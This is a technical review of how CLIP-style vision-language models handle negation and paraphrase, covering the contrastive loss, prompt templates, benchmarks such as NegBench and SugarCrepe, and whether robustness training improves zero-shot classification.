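# Robustness of CLIP-Style Models to Negation and Paraphrase, and Whether It Improves Zero-Shot Classification

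## CLIP, zero-shot classification, and changes of wording

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a machine-learning model that scores how well text fits an image. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced it at OpenAI in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), and the many models that other groups have since built on the same plan are called CLIP-style models. Their best-known use is zero-shot classification, or sorting images into classes without training on labelled examples of those classes. The user writes a short sentence for each class, and the answer is the class whose sentence scores highest against the image.

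CLIP-style models classify images zero-shot by comparing them with sentences that describe the classes, so the results depend on how well the models handle sentences. They do badly with negation, which radically changes a text's meaning with very few words, and with paraphrase, which changes many words but keeps the meaning. Ngan, Townsend and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Paraphrasing and Negation*, note that inserting "not" or "without" into a caption often fails to change how CLIP matches it to images, because the model represents the new sentence much like the old one. Several groups have trained models to handle negation, paraphrase or both better, and some report that zero-shot classification improves as well.

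### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP-style model contains two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that does the same with a sentence. Radford and colleagues used a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as their text encoder, with 63 million parameters at its base size. It condenses the whole sentence into the activations at a single end marker, so one vector must represent the effect of a "not" along with everything else in the sentence. A linear projection then maps each network's output into a shared space, and the resulting vectors are called embeddings.

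The model then normalises each embedding to length 1 by dividing it by its length. The similarity of image $i$ and text $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which for vectors of length 1 is their dot product, $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$. It can range from −1 to 1.

Radford and colleagues trained both encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of $N$ = 32,768 pairs. A batch allows $N^2$ pairings of an image with a text, of which $N$ are right. The contrastive loss, which training drives down, is

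$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption of image $i$ among all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the true image for caption $i$ among all the images. The loss is symmetric because it averages the two directions, and it approaches zero as both probabilities approach 1.

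The model learns the temperature $\tau$ along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) report in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* that $\tau$ converges to 0.01 in CLIP. At that temperature, a difference in similarity of 0.01 makes one caption 2.7 times as probable as another, and a difference of 0.03 makes it 20 times as probable. This magnification matters because the raw similarities are close together and far below 1, even for a caption that fits perfectly. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. This separation is called the modality gap, and Mager and colleagues argue that the loss produces it at low temperatures.

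The wrong captions in this loss are the captions of other images. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) note that the method assumes these captions are unrelated to the image, which is only roughly true. They replaced the softmax (the fractions above) with a separate yes-or-no decision for every pairing, and their SigLIP models classify images in the same way as CLIP. With either loss, a random batch rarely contains both "a dog with a ball" and "a dog without a ball". A text encoder can therefore reach a low loss by encoding "dog" and "ball" and giving "without" little weight. The obvious fix is to add such captions to the batch deliberately, as *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024) did with negated captions.

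### Classifying one image

Suppose the image shows a dog and the possible classes are dog, cat and horse. The user puts each class name into a prompt template, a sentence with a gap in it, such as "a photo of a {class}". The text encoder embeds the three prompts, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the model computes three cosine similarities. It divides them by the temperature, exponentiates them, and scales the results to add up to 1. With invented similarities of realistic size and $\tau$ = 0.01:

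| Class prompt | Similarity | Similarity / τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a dog" | 0.27 | 27 | 95.0% |
| "a photo of a cat" | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| "a photo of a horse" | 0.21 | 21 | 0.2% |

The answer is "dog". At the initial temperature of 0.07, the same similarities would give 48%, 31% and 20%, and the answer would still be "dog", because temperature changes the confidence without changing the ranking of the classes. Top-1 accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct.

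Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. In the example, that classifier is three text vectors, and only the order of their scores affects the answer. If further training lowered all three similarities by 0.05, accuracy would not change. The scores of sentences that are not on the list have no effect either. A model could get better at negation by learning to give "a photo without a dog" a very low score for this image, and still return the same answers as before.

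### What templates and averaging gain

Radford and colleagues give two reasons why bare class names make poor prompts. First, some names are ambiguous. ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 classes, contains both the construction crane and the bird, and in a set of pet photographs "boxer" means a dog, not an athlete. Second, the texts in CLIP's training data were usually full sentences and rarely single words. Replacing the bare name with "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Adding context for the task, such as "a type of pet" for cat and dog breeds, helped on other datasets.

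They gained more by averaging over 80 templates, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}". They put each class name into every template, embedded the resulting texts, and used the mean of the embeddings as the vector for that class. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, describe the remaining step of normalising the mean to length 1. Averaging added 3.5 points on ImageNet, for a total gain of almost 5 over bare names, and the best CLIP model reached 76.2%. Across 36 datasets, templates and averaging together also added almost 5 points, about as much as a fourfold increase in computing power. The user computes the extra text embeddings once and can then classify any number of images with them.

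Newer models gain less from prompt templates. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested SigLIP 2, a successor to SigLIP, on ImageNet. It scored 83.5% with bare class names and 85.0% with the average of seven templates. Single templates ranged from 79.9% ("a origami {class name}") to 84.5%. The class names mattered as much as the sentence around them. Accuracy with bare names fell to 81.1% when the original ImageNet names replaced OpenAI's revised list.

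Volkov and colleagues also estimated the highest accuracy that changes of wording could achieve. When they used the correct answers to pick the best template for each class, accuracy rose to about 90%. No real user could reach that figure, and some of it is probably noise. For the class "polecat", the origami template scored 84% and the runner-up 52%, although the dataset contains no origami polecats. Only 32% of the images under that label are correctly labelled.

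### Changes that keep the meaning and changes that break it

Take an image whose true caption is "a brown dog holding a white frisbee", an example from Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*. One can change the caption in several ways:

| Change | Example | Still true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "a white frisbee in the grip of a brown dog" | yes |
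| Hard positive | "a brown dog grasping a white frisbee" | yes |
| Hard negative | "a white dog holding a brown frisbee" | no |
| Negation of the caption's claim | "a brown dog not holding a white frisbee" | no |
| Negation of something absent | "a brown dog holding a white frisbee, with no cat around" | yes |
| Contradiction without a negating word | "a photo of an empty room" | no |

A hard positive is a caption that makes a minimal change to the original and is still true of the image, whereas a paraphrase may reword the whole sentence. A hard negative is just as close to the original in wording but is false. These captions are called hard because they are difficult to tell apart by their words alone.

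Negation and contradiction overlap but are not the same. A contradiction is any text that must be false if the original is true, whether or not it contains a "not". Ngan and colleagues treat negation as contradiction and paraphrase as equivalence, so a negated caption always belongs far from the image. Other training sets include negated captions that are true. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) generates sentences such as "There is a dog playing a ball, but not a boy around" as well as negations of the entire caption. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) trains on two kinds of negation and, for the absence-based kind, pulls the image towards both the original caption and the negated one. A model that had only learned to give a low score to every sentence containing "no" would fail on true negated captions.

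Kamath and colleagues require a model's score $s$ for an image $i$ to be lower with a hard negative $c_n$ than with the image's caption $c$, so that $s(c_n, i) < s(c, i)$. With a hard positive $c_p$, the score should stay about the same, so that $s(c_p, i) \approx s(c, i)$. The first requirement extends naturally to contradicting negations, and the second to paraphrases.

Training a model to give lower scores to captions with a changed meaning can also lower its scores for harmless rewordings. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, an image contains brown grass, but CLIP scores the false caption "blue grass" at 0.240, above "brown grass" at 0.236. A model trained further on hard negatives ranks the two correctly, at 0.143 and 0.152, but scores "chestnut grass", which is also true, at only 0.134. At a temperature of 0.01, that model would assign the original caption about six times the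 probability of its harmless rewording. When Kamath and colleagues also trained on hard positives, the scores were 0.240 for brown, 0.231 for blue and 0.241 for chestnut.

### The question, and three meanings of "transfer"

Does training a CLIP-style model to handle negation and paraphrase better raise its zero-shot accuracy with ordinary class prompts more than standard training on the same images and captions would?

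There is no obvious reason why robustness to negation or paraphrase should improve zero-shot classification. "A photo of a dog" contains no negation, and the prompts for a dataset all use the same template, or the same set of templates, and differ only in the class name. Any gain would be a side effect that needs explaining. Training for paraphrase robustness might make the embedding of "dog" depend less on the sentence around it, which could bring the performance of a single prompt closer to that of an average over many prompts. The room for improvement is limited, because averaging added 3.5 points over the default template for CLIP and half a point over the best single template for SigLIP 2, and an evaluation that averages its templates already has most of that gain. The link is less direct for negation. Training that separates sentences with nearly the same words might also sharpen the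 differences between class names, or it might distort embeddings that already worked for classification.

Authors also mean different things when they write that robustness "transfers" to classification.

1. **Higher accuracy with ordinary prompts.** The model gets more images right with "a photo of a {class}". This is the sense in the question above.
2. **Stable accuracy across wordings.** The model does about equally well whichever template the user happens to write.
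3. **Correct behaviour with negated prompts.** Given "this is not a photo of a {class}" for every class, the model stops picking the class that the image shows.

In *Modeling Variants of Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured stability across wordings. They had GPT-4 write 1,000 templates that varied in articles, synonyms, length, grammatical person, tense and sentiment, and they compared groups of templates within each type. Their score is the gap between the best group and the average of the others, as a percentage of the best. For CLIP it averaged 2.3% on ImageNet and 13.6% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, so the harm from a poorly chosen template depends heavily on the task. Their own method, which learns from labelled images, brought the gap close to zero. A small gap doesn't prove high accuracy, since a model can be equally mediocre with every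 template. *PRSM* (2025) applies a similar idea to image search, measuring how far the ranking of results shifts when the query is paraphrased.

With negated prompts, every class except the one in the image gives a true statement. For the dog image, "this is not a photo of a cat" and "this is not a photo of a horse" are both true. Ngan and colleagues therefore count it as a success when the model picks any class but the dog, so low accuracy on negated prompts is the desired result. Later sections call the gap between ordinary and negated accuracy the accuracy delta (Δ). It can widen even if ordinary accuracy stays the same or falls.

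### What a gain is measured against

Almost all the models in this literature are fine-tuned from someone else's pretrained weights, called the starting checkpoint. These are often OpenAI's CLIP weights or those of one of the open models that Cherti and colleagues trained on up to two billion public image-text pairs. The fine-tuned baseline is a copy of the checkpoint trained further on the same images and captions as the new method, but without the new loss terms. Comparing a new method with the checkpoint shows whether the user ends up with a better classifier, but the extra training alone could explain any improvement. Only a comparison with the fine-tuned baseline shows whether the new loss terms contributed.

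The two comparisons can give opposite results, because ordinary further training tends to make the model worse. Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP*, continued training a released CLIP model with standard recipes and saw ImageNet accuracy drop sharply in the first epoch, even when the new data were the same as the pretraining data. They attribute the drop to the optimiser, which starts with poor estimates of its running statistics and so makes harmful updates to good weights. After they fixed this and adjusted the loss, accuracy on ImageNet and related tests rose above the checkpoint by up to 2.5 points, without any special training on negation or paraphrase. A gain of that size in a negation study could therefore come from a less disruptive training recipe.

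In their work on the modality gap, Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. Their modified loss reached 54.0% on ImageNet, against 51.9% for the ordinary loss, but both fine-tuned models are almost certainly worse ImageNet classifiers than the checkpoint they came from. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports 63.3% for the released CLIP model, even with a coarser image encoder than the one Mager and colleagues used. Differences in prompts are unlikely to account for the nine-point gap.

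Some studies also freeze the image encoder and train only the text encoder. Ngan and colleagues did this with one of the open checkpoints, and kept a baseline that used the contrastive loss alone. Freezing makes the results easier to interpret because every image keeps its old embedding, so any change in accuracy must come from changes in the embeddings of the class prompts. It also limits what training can achieve. If the image encoder places two species of flower at nearly the same point, no change to the text embeddings will separate them.

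## How pretrained models respond to negation and rewording

Benchmarks of negation and paraphrase give a model one image with a few similar captions, or one caption with many images, and record which pairing the model scores highest. Chance accuracy ranges from 25% to 50%, so raw scores cannot be compared across benchmarks. A score near chance does not always mean that a model is guessing. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are for models not specifically trained to handle negation or paraphrase.

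### True captions against negated ones

*Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* introduced CC-Neg, a set of 228,246 triples, each with an image, its true caption and a negated caption. The images and true captions come from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web pictures. Google's language model PaLM-2 split each true caption into a subject and one or more statements about it, then rewrote the caption to negate one of those statements with "no", "not" or "without". For example, "A woman walks her dog on the beach" became "A woman walks on the beach without her dog".

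A model passes a triple of an image, its true caption and a negated caption if it scores the true caption as the better match for the image. Its original-over-negated accuracy is the share of triples it passes, and guessing would give 50%. The ViT-B/32 version of OpenAI's CLIP, a small model that most of these studies use, scored 66.4%. Two other pretrained vision-language models, BLIP and FLAVA, scored 63.5% and 60.8%. Accuracy fell as the captions grew more complex, and on the most complex ones every model but CLIP was close to 50%.

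Even these scores may overstate the effect of the negating word, because the rewriting can change other words too. "A city street with colorful billboards" became "A city street without billboards", and a model that ignored "without" might still score the original higher because of "colorful". CC-Neg also has a shortcut. The caption with the negating word is always the false one, so a program could score 100% without the image by always choosing the other caption. *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) left negation out of its benchmark for this reason. Pretrained CLIP clearly does not use the shortcut, but a model trained on such captions could learn it, so a high CC-Neg score after training is weak evidence that the model understands negation.

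### NegBench: four captions, some of them negated

The shortcut does not work on NegBench, where negated captions can be true. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built it from existing image, video and medical datasets, with 79,000 examples in 18 task variations. For each picture they listed objects that it contains and objects that it lacks but that often appear in such scenes. They then wrote captions from three templates, which the language model Llama 3.1 reworded for variety:

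- Affirmation: "This image includes A (and C)."
- Negation: "This image does not include B."
- Hybrid: "This image includes A but not B."

Each multiple-choice question has one true caption and three false ones, so random guessing would score 25%. The part based on COCO photographs has 5,914 questions, according to *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (2026), which translated those questions into six more languages. Most models that Alhamoud and colleagues tested scored close to 25%. The best result was 39%, for OpenAI's CLIP on the COCO questions.

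These averages hide a large difference between question types. Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, sorted the questions by the template of the correct answer. They tested CLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMV2, a model from Apple whose image encoder learned by generating images and text piece by piece:

| Model and dataset | Affirmation | Negation | Hybrid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | 70.0% | 6.6% | 38.4% | 39.2% |
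| AIMV2, COCO | 52.1% | 16.6% | 30.5% | 33.5% |
| SigLIP 2, COCO | 45.8% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 29.8% |
| CLIP, VOC2007 | 80.9% | 3.0% | 58.0% | 37.9% |
| AIMV2, VOC2007 | 64.5% | 9.1% | 42.6% | 31.4% |
| SigLIP 2, VOC2007 | 55.9% | 3.8% | 39.9% | 26.8% |

Random guessing would score 25% in every column, so a model that scores 3% must be wrong in a consistent way. Ignoring the word "not" is enough to produce that score. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat, and the correct caption is "This image does not include a cat". One of the false captions is "This image does not include a dog". A model that only matches nouns to objects will choose the false caption because the picture contains a dog. When the correct caption simply lists objects that are present, matching nouns usually gives the right answer. Alhamoud and colleagues checked the errors and found that most models did often choose captions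 that said a visible object was absent, a tendency they call affirmation bias.

NegBench also has a retrieval task, in which the model searches a collection for the image that fits a query. Each query is an ordinary caption with a statement about something absent, such as "There is no x in the image", added before or after it. The usual measure is recall@5, the share of queries for which the labelled image ranks in the top five. Ranjbar and colleagues found that adding the negated statement lowered CLIP's recall@5 on COCO from 54.8% to 47.9% and SigLIP 2's from 68.7% to 57.2%. These drops are small compared with the failures on multiple-choice questions, probably because most of the query still describes the right image.

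### Larger and newer models

Alhamoud and colleagues tested CLIP models of three sizes, from 86 million to 632 million parameters, all trained on the same 400 million public image-text pairs. The larger models did no better on the multiple-choice questions, and neither did SigLIP or AIMV2. Ranjbar and colleagues found the same for OpenAI's models, which scored 39.2%, 41.4% and 38.5% on the COCO questions, from smallest to largest.

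Newer encoders have not changed this. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, tested nine pretrained models, including three sizes of SigLIP 2. Their CLIP models came from training on two billion public pairs, and their EVA-02 models are a later CLIP-style family. The last column shows recall@5 on COCO with ordinary captions, as a measure of general ability:

| Model, smallest to largest within each family | COCO questions | VOC2007 questions | Ordinary recall@5 |
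|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 24.4% | 27.2% | 65.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 25.4% | 25.3% | 70.8% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 30.2% | 31.9% | 73.2% |
| EVA-02 ViT-B/16 | 30.2% | 27.8% | 66.6% |
| EVA-02 ViT-L/14 | 31.5% | 31.9% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.8% | 31.1% | 72.3% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 27.1% | 27.3% | 73.2% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 25.2% | 24.1% | 77.1% |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 23.9% | 23.8% | 78.0% |

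Larger SigLIP 2 models are better at ordinary retrieval but slightly worse at negation. SigLIP 2 reached 85% on ImageNet in tests by Volkov and colleagues, well above the best original CLIP model, yet it answers negation questions at about chance level. A model can therefore be an excellent zero-shot classifier without handling negation. Training on negation might still improve classification, but poor handling of negation is clearly not what has held it back.

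Embedding models built on multimodal language models, which take in both images and text, do better on average, though very unevenly. Like CLIP, they turn each image and each text into a vector and compare the two. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, ran several on NegBench's multiple-choice questions:

| Embedding model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding (2B, 8B) | 53.2% | 38.9% |
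| GME (2B, 7B) | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| UniME (2B, 7B) | 33.2% | 17.6% |

VLM2Vec, another model of this kind, scored 48.9%. Larger models again did not consistently score higher. Qwen3-VL-8B, from the same family as Qwen3-VL-Embedding, scored 73.9% when Song and colleagues used it as an ordinary multimodal language model rather than an embedding model.

Another result from Song and colleagues suggests that compressing a whole sentence into one vector doesn't fully explain the loss. A reranker reads the text and image together and rates how well they match, so it doesn't need to compress either one, yet the 8B Qwen3-VL reranker scored only 26.1%. They conclude that the usual training for rerankers erodes sensitivity to negation.

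Their figures for older encoders call for more caution. They report 2.5% for SigLIP 2 on NegBench retrieval and suggest that its sigmoid loss is the cause. A fault in the test set-up is more likely, because Kim et al. and Ranjbar et al. measured between 57% and 72% recall@5 on the COCO part of that task.

### SugarCrepe: false captions that text alone cannot expose

On the first benchmarks for small changes of wording, a model could score well by spotting odd sentences, a shortcut much like the one in CC-Neg. The hard negatives came from simple rules that replaced, swapped or shuffled words, and were often absurd or ungrammatical, such as "The grass is eating the horse". Hsieh and colleagues tested two programs that never see the image: Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. On 9 of 10 existing tasks, at least one of them beat the best of 17 pretrained CLIP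 models.

SugarCrepe, their replacement, has 7,512 examples, each with a COCO image, a true caption and a hard negative, so chance accuracy is 50%. ChatGPT wrote the hard negatives, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical, and people removed any that were true of the image. Hsieh and colleagues then selected examples so that Vera, which picks the more plausible caption, and the grammar checker, which picks the more grammatical one, both score about 50%.

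The hard negatives replace, swap or add a detail. In one swap, "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches" becomes "Group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches". CLIP ViT-B/32 is right 91% of the time when the false caption replaces an object, but only 61% when it swaps two objects. People score between 97% and 100% on every type. More data and larger models help a lot with added objects, where the best model reaches 93%, but much less with swapped objects, where no model exceeds 68%.

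Hsieh and colleagues also compared models' SugarCrepe scores with their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The two had a positive correlation of at least 0.75 for every type of hard negative. This is the best evidence from pretrained models that sensitivity to wording rises with classification accuracy, but it is weak evidence that one causes the other, because the models' training sets ranged from 13 million to 13 billion examples and more data would be expected to improve both scores. The SigLIP 2 results show that the pattern does not extend to negation.

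### SugarCrepe++: two ways to be right

A model can pass SugarCrepe by rejecting a false caption even if it would also reject a harmless rewording of the true one. To catch this, Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, added a second true caption to 4,757 of the SugarCrepe examples. The language model Mistral 7B wrote these captions, and two human experts corrected them. One example has these three:

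- True: "A tractor and two boats beside the water"
- True, reworded: "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water"
- False: "A tractor and two boats far from the water"

The false caption shares more words with the first true caption than the reworded true caption does. A model passes only if it scores both true captions above the false one for the image. The chance pass rate is 33%, because random scores would put the false caption last that often.

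Dumpala and colleagues also ran a text-only version, in which the two true captions must be more similar to each other than either is to the false one. Chance is again 33%. The table shows their results for CLIP ViT-B/32, with human scores for the version with images:

| How the false caption differs | SugarCrepe (chance 50%) | SugarCrepe++ (chance 33%) | SugarCrepe++, text only (chance 33%) | People, SugarCrepe++ |
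|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 90.9% | 86.8% | 83.7% | 100% |
| Attribute replaced | 80.3% | 65.6% | 59.1% | 100% |
| Relation replaced | 70.5% | 56.3% | 38.6% | 100% |
| Attributes swapped | 65.0% | 45.2% | 33.0% | 96.7% |
| Objects swapped | 59.2% | 45.2% | 19.7% | 100% |

CLIP scores lower on SugarCrepe++ than on SugarCrepe partly because the chance level is lower. For swapped objects, CLIP gets 18% of the way from chance to a perfect score on both benchmarks, so the extra caption makes no difference. For replaced attributes, that share falls from 61% on SugarCrepe to 48% on SugarCrepe++, so rewording does cause additional errors.

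The text-only score of 19.7% is well below chance. When two objects are swapped, CLIP's text encoder usually places the false sentence closer to a true one than the two true sentences are to each other, because the false sentence reuses the same words. Text-only language models also have trouble with swapped objects. The best one that Dumpala and colleagues tested scored only 47%, compared with 97% for people.

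Rejecting false captions and accepting paraphrases are also separate skills. ALBEF, another pretrained vision-language model, scores 63.2% on SugarCrepe's swapped objects, compared with CLIP's 59.2%. But on SugarCrepe++, which also tests paraphrases, ALBEF scores 28.9%, far behind CLIP and below chance.

Scale also has mixed effects here. The largest CLIP model in the study has 17 times as many parameters as ViT-B/32 and was trained on five times as many image-text pairs. It scored 12 points higher than ViT-B/32 on swapped attributes and 11 points higher on replaced attributes, but less than half a point higher on swapped objects. The embedding models that Song and colleagues tested average between 53% and 71% over the five types, compared with 60% for CLIP in the results of Dumpala and colleagues. Pretrained models of every kind handle paraphrase partly well, unlike negation.

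### How far a small edit moves a ranking

Someone searching a video archive may type a full sentence, a few keywords or a sentence with a typo. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, measured how much such differences alter the results. They took 190 queries from TRECVID, a yearly evaluation of video search, and used seven CLIP-style models to rank about one million video frames for each query. Then they edited the queries and ranked the frames again. The edits fall into three classes:

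| Class | Edits |
|---|---|
| Lexical | typos, upper or lower case, punctuation |
| Syntactic | keeping only keywords or nouns, in the original or a shuffled order |
| Semantic | synonyms, paraphrases |

To compare the rankings before and after an edit, Tran and Rossetto used rank-biased overlap. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the top $k$ frames in the two rankings, its standard definition is

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k \ge 1} p^{\,k-1}\,\frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

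The fraction is the share of frames that the two top-$k$ lists have in common. With $p$ = 0.99, each depth counts 1% less than the one before it, so agreement near the top matters most. RBO is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. Instability is 1 − RBO. The baseline across models and edits was 0.568, so the original and edited queries shared about 43% of their results under this weighting.

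Paraphrases and synonyms changed the rankings a great deal, even though they keep the meaning. Cutting a query down to its keywords or nouns also changed them a great deal, but that removes information, so some change is appropriate. Shuffling the words had less effect than removing them, in line with other signs that CLIP gives little weight to word order. Lexical edits had the least effect, but even adding a full stop changed the rankings, when it should make no difference.

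An edit that moves the text embedding further will naturally change the ranking more. Tran and Rossetto therefore defined a brittleness index that corrects for this:

$$B = \log\frac{\text{instability} \times d_{\text{queries}}}{d_{\text{edit}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{edit}}$ is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the original and edited query, and $d_{\text{queries}}$ is the average distance between different original queries. Lexical edits had the highest brittleness. They barely moved the embedding but reordered the results more than such a small movement would suggest. Two models were less brittle than the rest: one fine-tuned to withstand single-character changes, and one with a large language model as its text encoder. The second was also the most robust to paraphrases, but it did poorly on queries reduced to keywords.

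These results do not carry over directly to classification. The study measured whether two rankings agree, not whether either is correct, and many of the million frames have such similar scores that a tiny shift can reorder them. A classifier chooses among far fewer options. A new template also changes all the class prompts in the same way, which can leave their order unchanged. This probably explains why the template mattered so little on ImageNet in Li and colleagues' tests, though its larger effect on satellite images shows that predictions are not always stable when the template changes.

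### What retrieval scores can show about negation

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, object to using recall to measure how well models handle negation. NegBench labels one image as correct for each query, but COCO contains many similar scenes. For a query about a clean, empty kitchen with no person in sight, CLIP can return a different empty kitchen and get no credit. Recall also doesn't distinguish an image of the wrong scene from an image of the right scene that contains the object the query excludes.

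The alternative uses a multimodal language model as a judge. For each query, a language model writes two yes-or-no questions, the first about whether the retrieved image shows the content the query describes and the second about whether the negated object is present. The judge, a version of Qwen3-VL, answers the second question only if the answer to the first is yes. An image passes if it has the right content and lacks the negated object. This is easier than answering NegBench's multiple-choice questions, because the judge only has to determine whether something is visible. Judges with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters gave scores within about two points of each other.

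Sammani and colleagues applied both measures to the top-ranked image for each NegBench query. They compared CLIP with three fine-tuned versions of it: CoN-CLIP, from *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better*; CLIP-CC12M, which Alhamoud and colleagues trained on synthetic negated captions; and NegCLIP, which learned from COCO captions and hard negatives. The last column below is the fourth divided by the third:

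| Model | Recall@1 | Right content | Right content, negated object absent | Share of right-content images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24% | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| CoN-CLIP | 26% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| CLIP-CC12M | 28% | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 37% | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |

Every model scores higher under the judge than under recall, so recall did count many acceptable results as misses, but the ranking of the models stays the same. The judge's scores also show that NegCLIP leads almost entirely because it finds the right content more often. Among results with the right content, the negated object is absent about as often for NegCLIP as for plain CLIP. Sammani and colleagues credit the variety of NegCLIP's training captions, but NegCLIP was trained on COCO and the test images also come from COCO, so familiarity with that kind of picture and caption may explain much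 of the gain.

The order of the models does change on SimpleNeg, a set of 900 short queries that Sammani and colleagues wrote to test a way of shifting text embeddings along a "negation direction". One query is for "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". With the 32-billion-parameter judge, CLIP's top image passed 44.9% of the time, NegCLIP's 46.0% and CLIP-CC12M's 53.1%. CoN-CLIP fell to 30.7%, and Sammani and colleagues show it returning images unrelated to the query. On these simpler queries, a model trained on negation can look slightly better than CLIP or much worse, depending on the test.

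A pass rate of 85% among images with the right content may not mean that CLIP understands negation. Kim and colleagues point out that the wanted and the unwanted object rarely appear together in a large, unfiltered collection. A model that ignored "no traffic light" and searched only for cars would therefore usually return a picture without a traffic light. The judge can confirm that the traffic light is absent, but not that the words "no traffic light" affected the result.

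Kim and colleagues therefore built COCO-Confusion, in which every search includes plausible wrong answers. For "A car is present but no traffic light", all the images contain cars, and the model must rank those without traffic lights above those with them. Models are scored by mean average precision, which is 100% when every correct image comes before every wrong one. The score expected by chance depends on how many of the images are correct, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret, but they show little progress between models. On queries with one wanted and one unwanted object, all nine pretrained models scored between 61.1% and 63.2%. The largest SigLIP 2 model, the best of them at ordinary retrieval, was near the bottom at 61.5%.

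The objections to recall do not apply to CC-Neg or NegBench's multiple-choice questions, where the candidate captions are fixed and exactly one is true. CLIP's 3% on negation questions is therefore still valid, and it is the clearest evidence that pretrained models largely ignore the word "not".

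## What the geometry and internals of the text encoder predict

When the image encoder is frozen, training on negation can affect accuracy only by moving the embeddings of the ordinary class prompts, and many such movements do not change accuracy.

### When the answer changes

Let $x$ be the embedding of an image and $t_k$ the embedding of the prompt for class $k$. The model prefers class $k$ to class $j$ exactly when

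$$x \cdot t_k - x \cdot t_j = x \cdot (t_k - t_j) > 0$$

For any two classes, CLIP's choice depends on the prompt embeddings only through their difference. Image embeddings whose dot product with this difference is zero form a flat boundary between the classes, and an image's predicted class changes only if a boundary moves across its embedding.

In an invented three-dimensional example, an image is at $x$ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), the prompt for "cat" is at (1, 0, 0) and the prompt for "dog" is at (0, 1, 0). The table shows the effect of moving the prompts. After each change, the model rescales the vectors to length 1.

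| Change to the prompts | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | cat |
| Add 1 to the third component of both | 0.57 | 0.42 | cat |
| Move "dog" to (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.80 | 0.96 | dog |
| Add 0.5 to the first component of both | 0.80 | 0.89 | dog |

Giving both prompts the same third component shrinks "cat"'s lead and makes the model less confident, but it still picks "cat". Moving only the "dog" prompt towards the image changes the answer.

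Adding 0.5 to the first component also shifts both prompt vectors equally, but it changes the prediction. Before rescaling, "cat" still leads by 1.2 to 1.0. The cat vector now has length 1.5 and the dog vector 1.12, so dividing the scores by these lengths puts "dog" ahead. A shared shift is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if it leaves all the class vectors equally long, as a shift perpendicular to all of them does.

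If the third component marks negation, with "not a cat" at (0.71, 0, 0.71) and "not a dog" at (0, 0.71, 0.71), a simple program could tell negated prompts from ordinary ones without error. The model would still pick "not a cat" for the picture of the cat, by 0.57 to 0.42, because the marker adds the same amount to both scores. To get the negated prompts right, training must also reverse the part that differs between the classes. With "not a cat" at (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and "not a dog" at (0, −0.6, 0.8), the scores are −0.48 and −0.36, and the model correctly picks "not a dog".

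The embeddings of the "cat" and "dog" prompts have not moved. A model could therefore learn negation by using a direction that all negated sentences share. Its accuracy delta would grow, but ordinary classification would not change.

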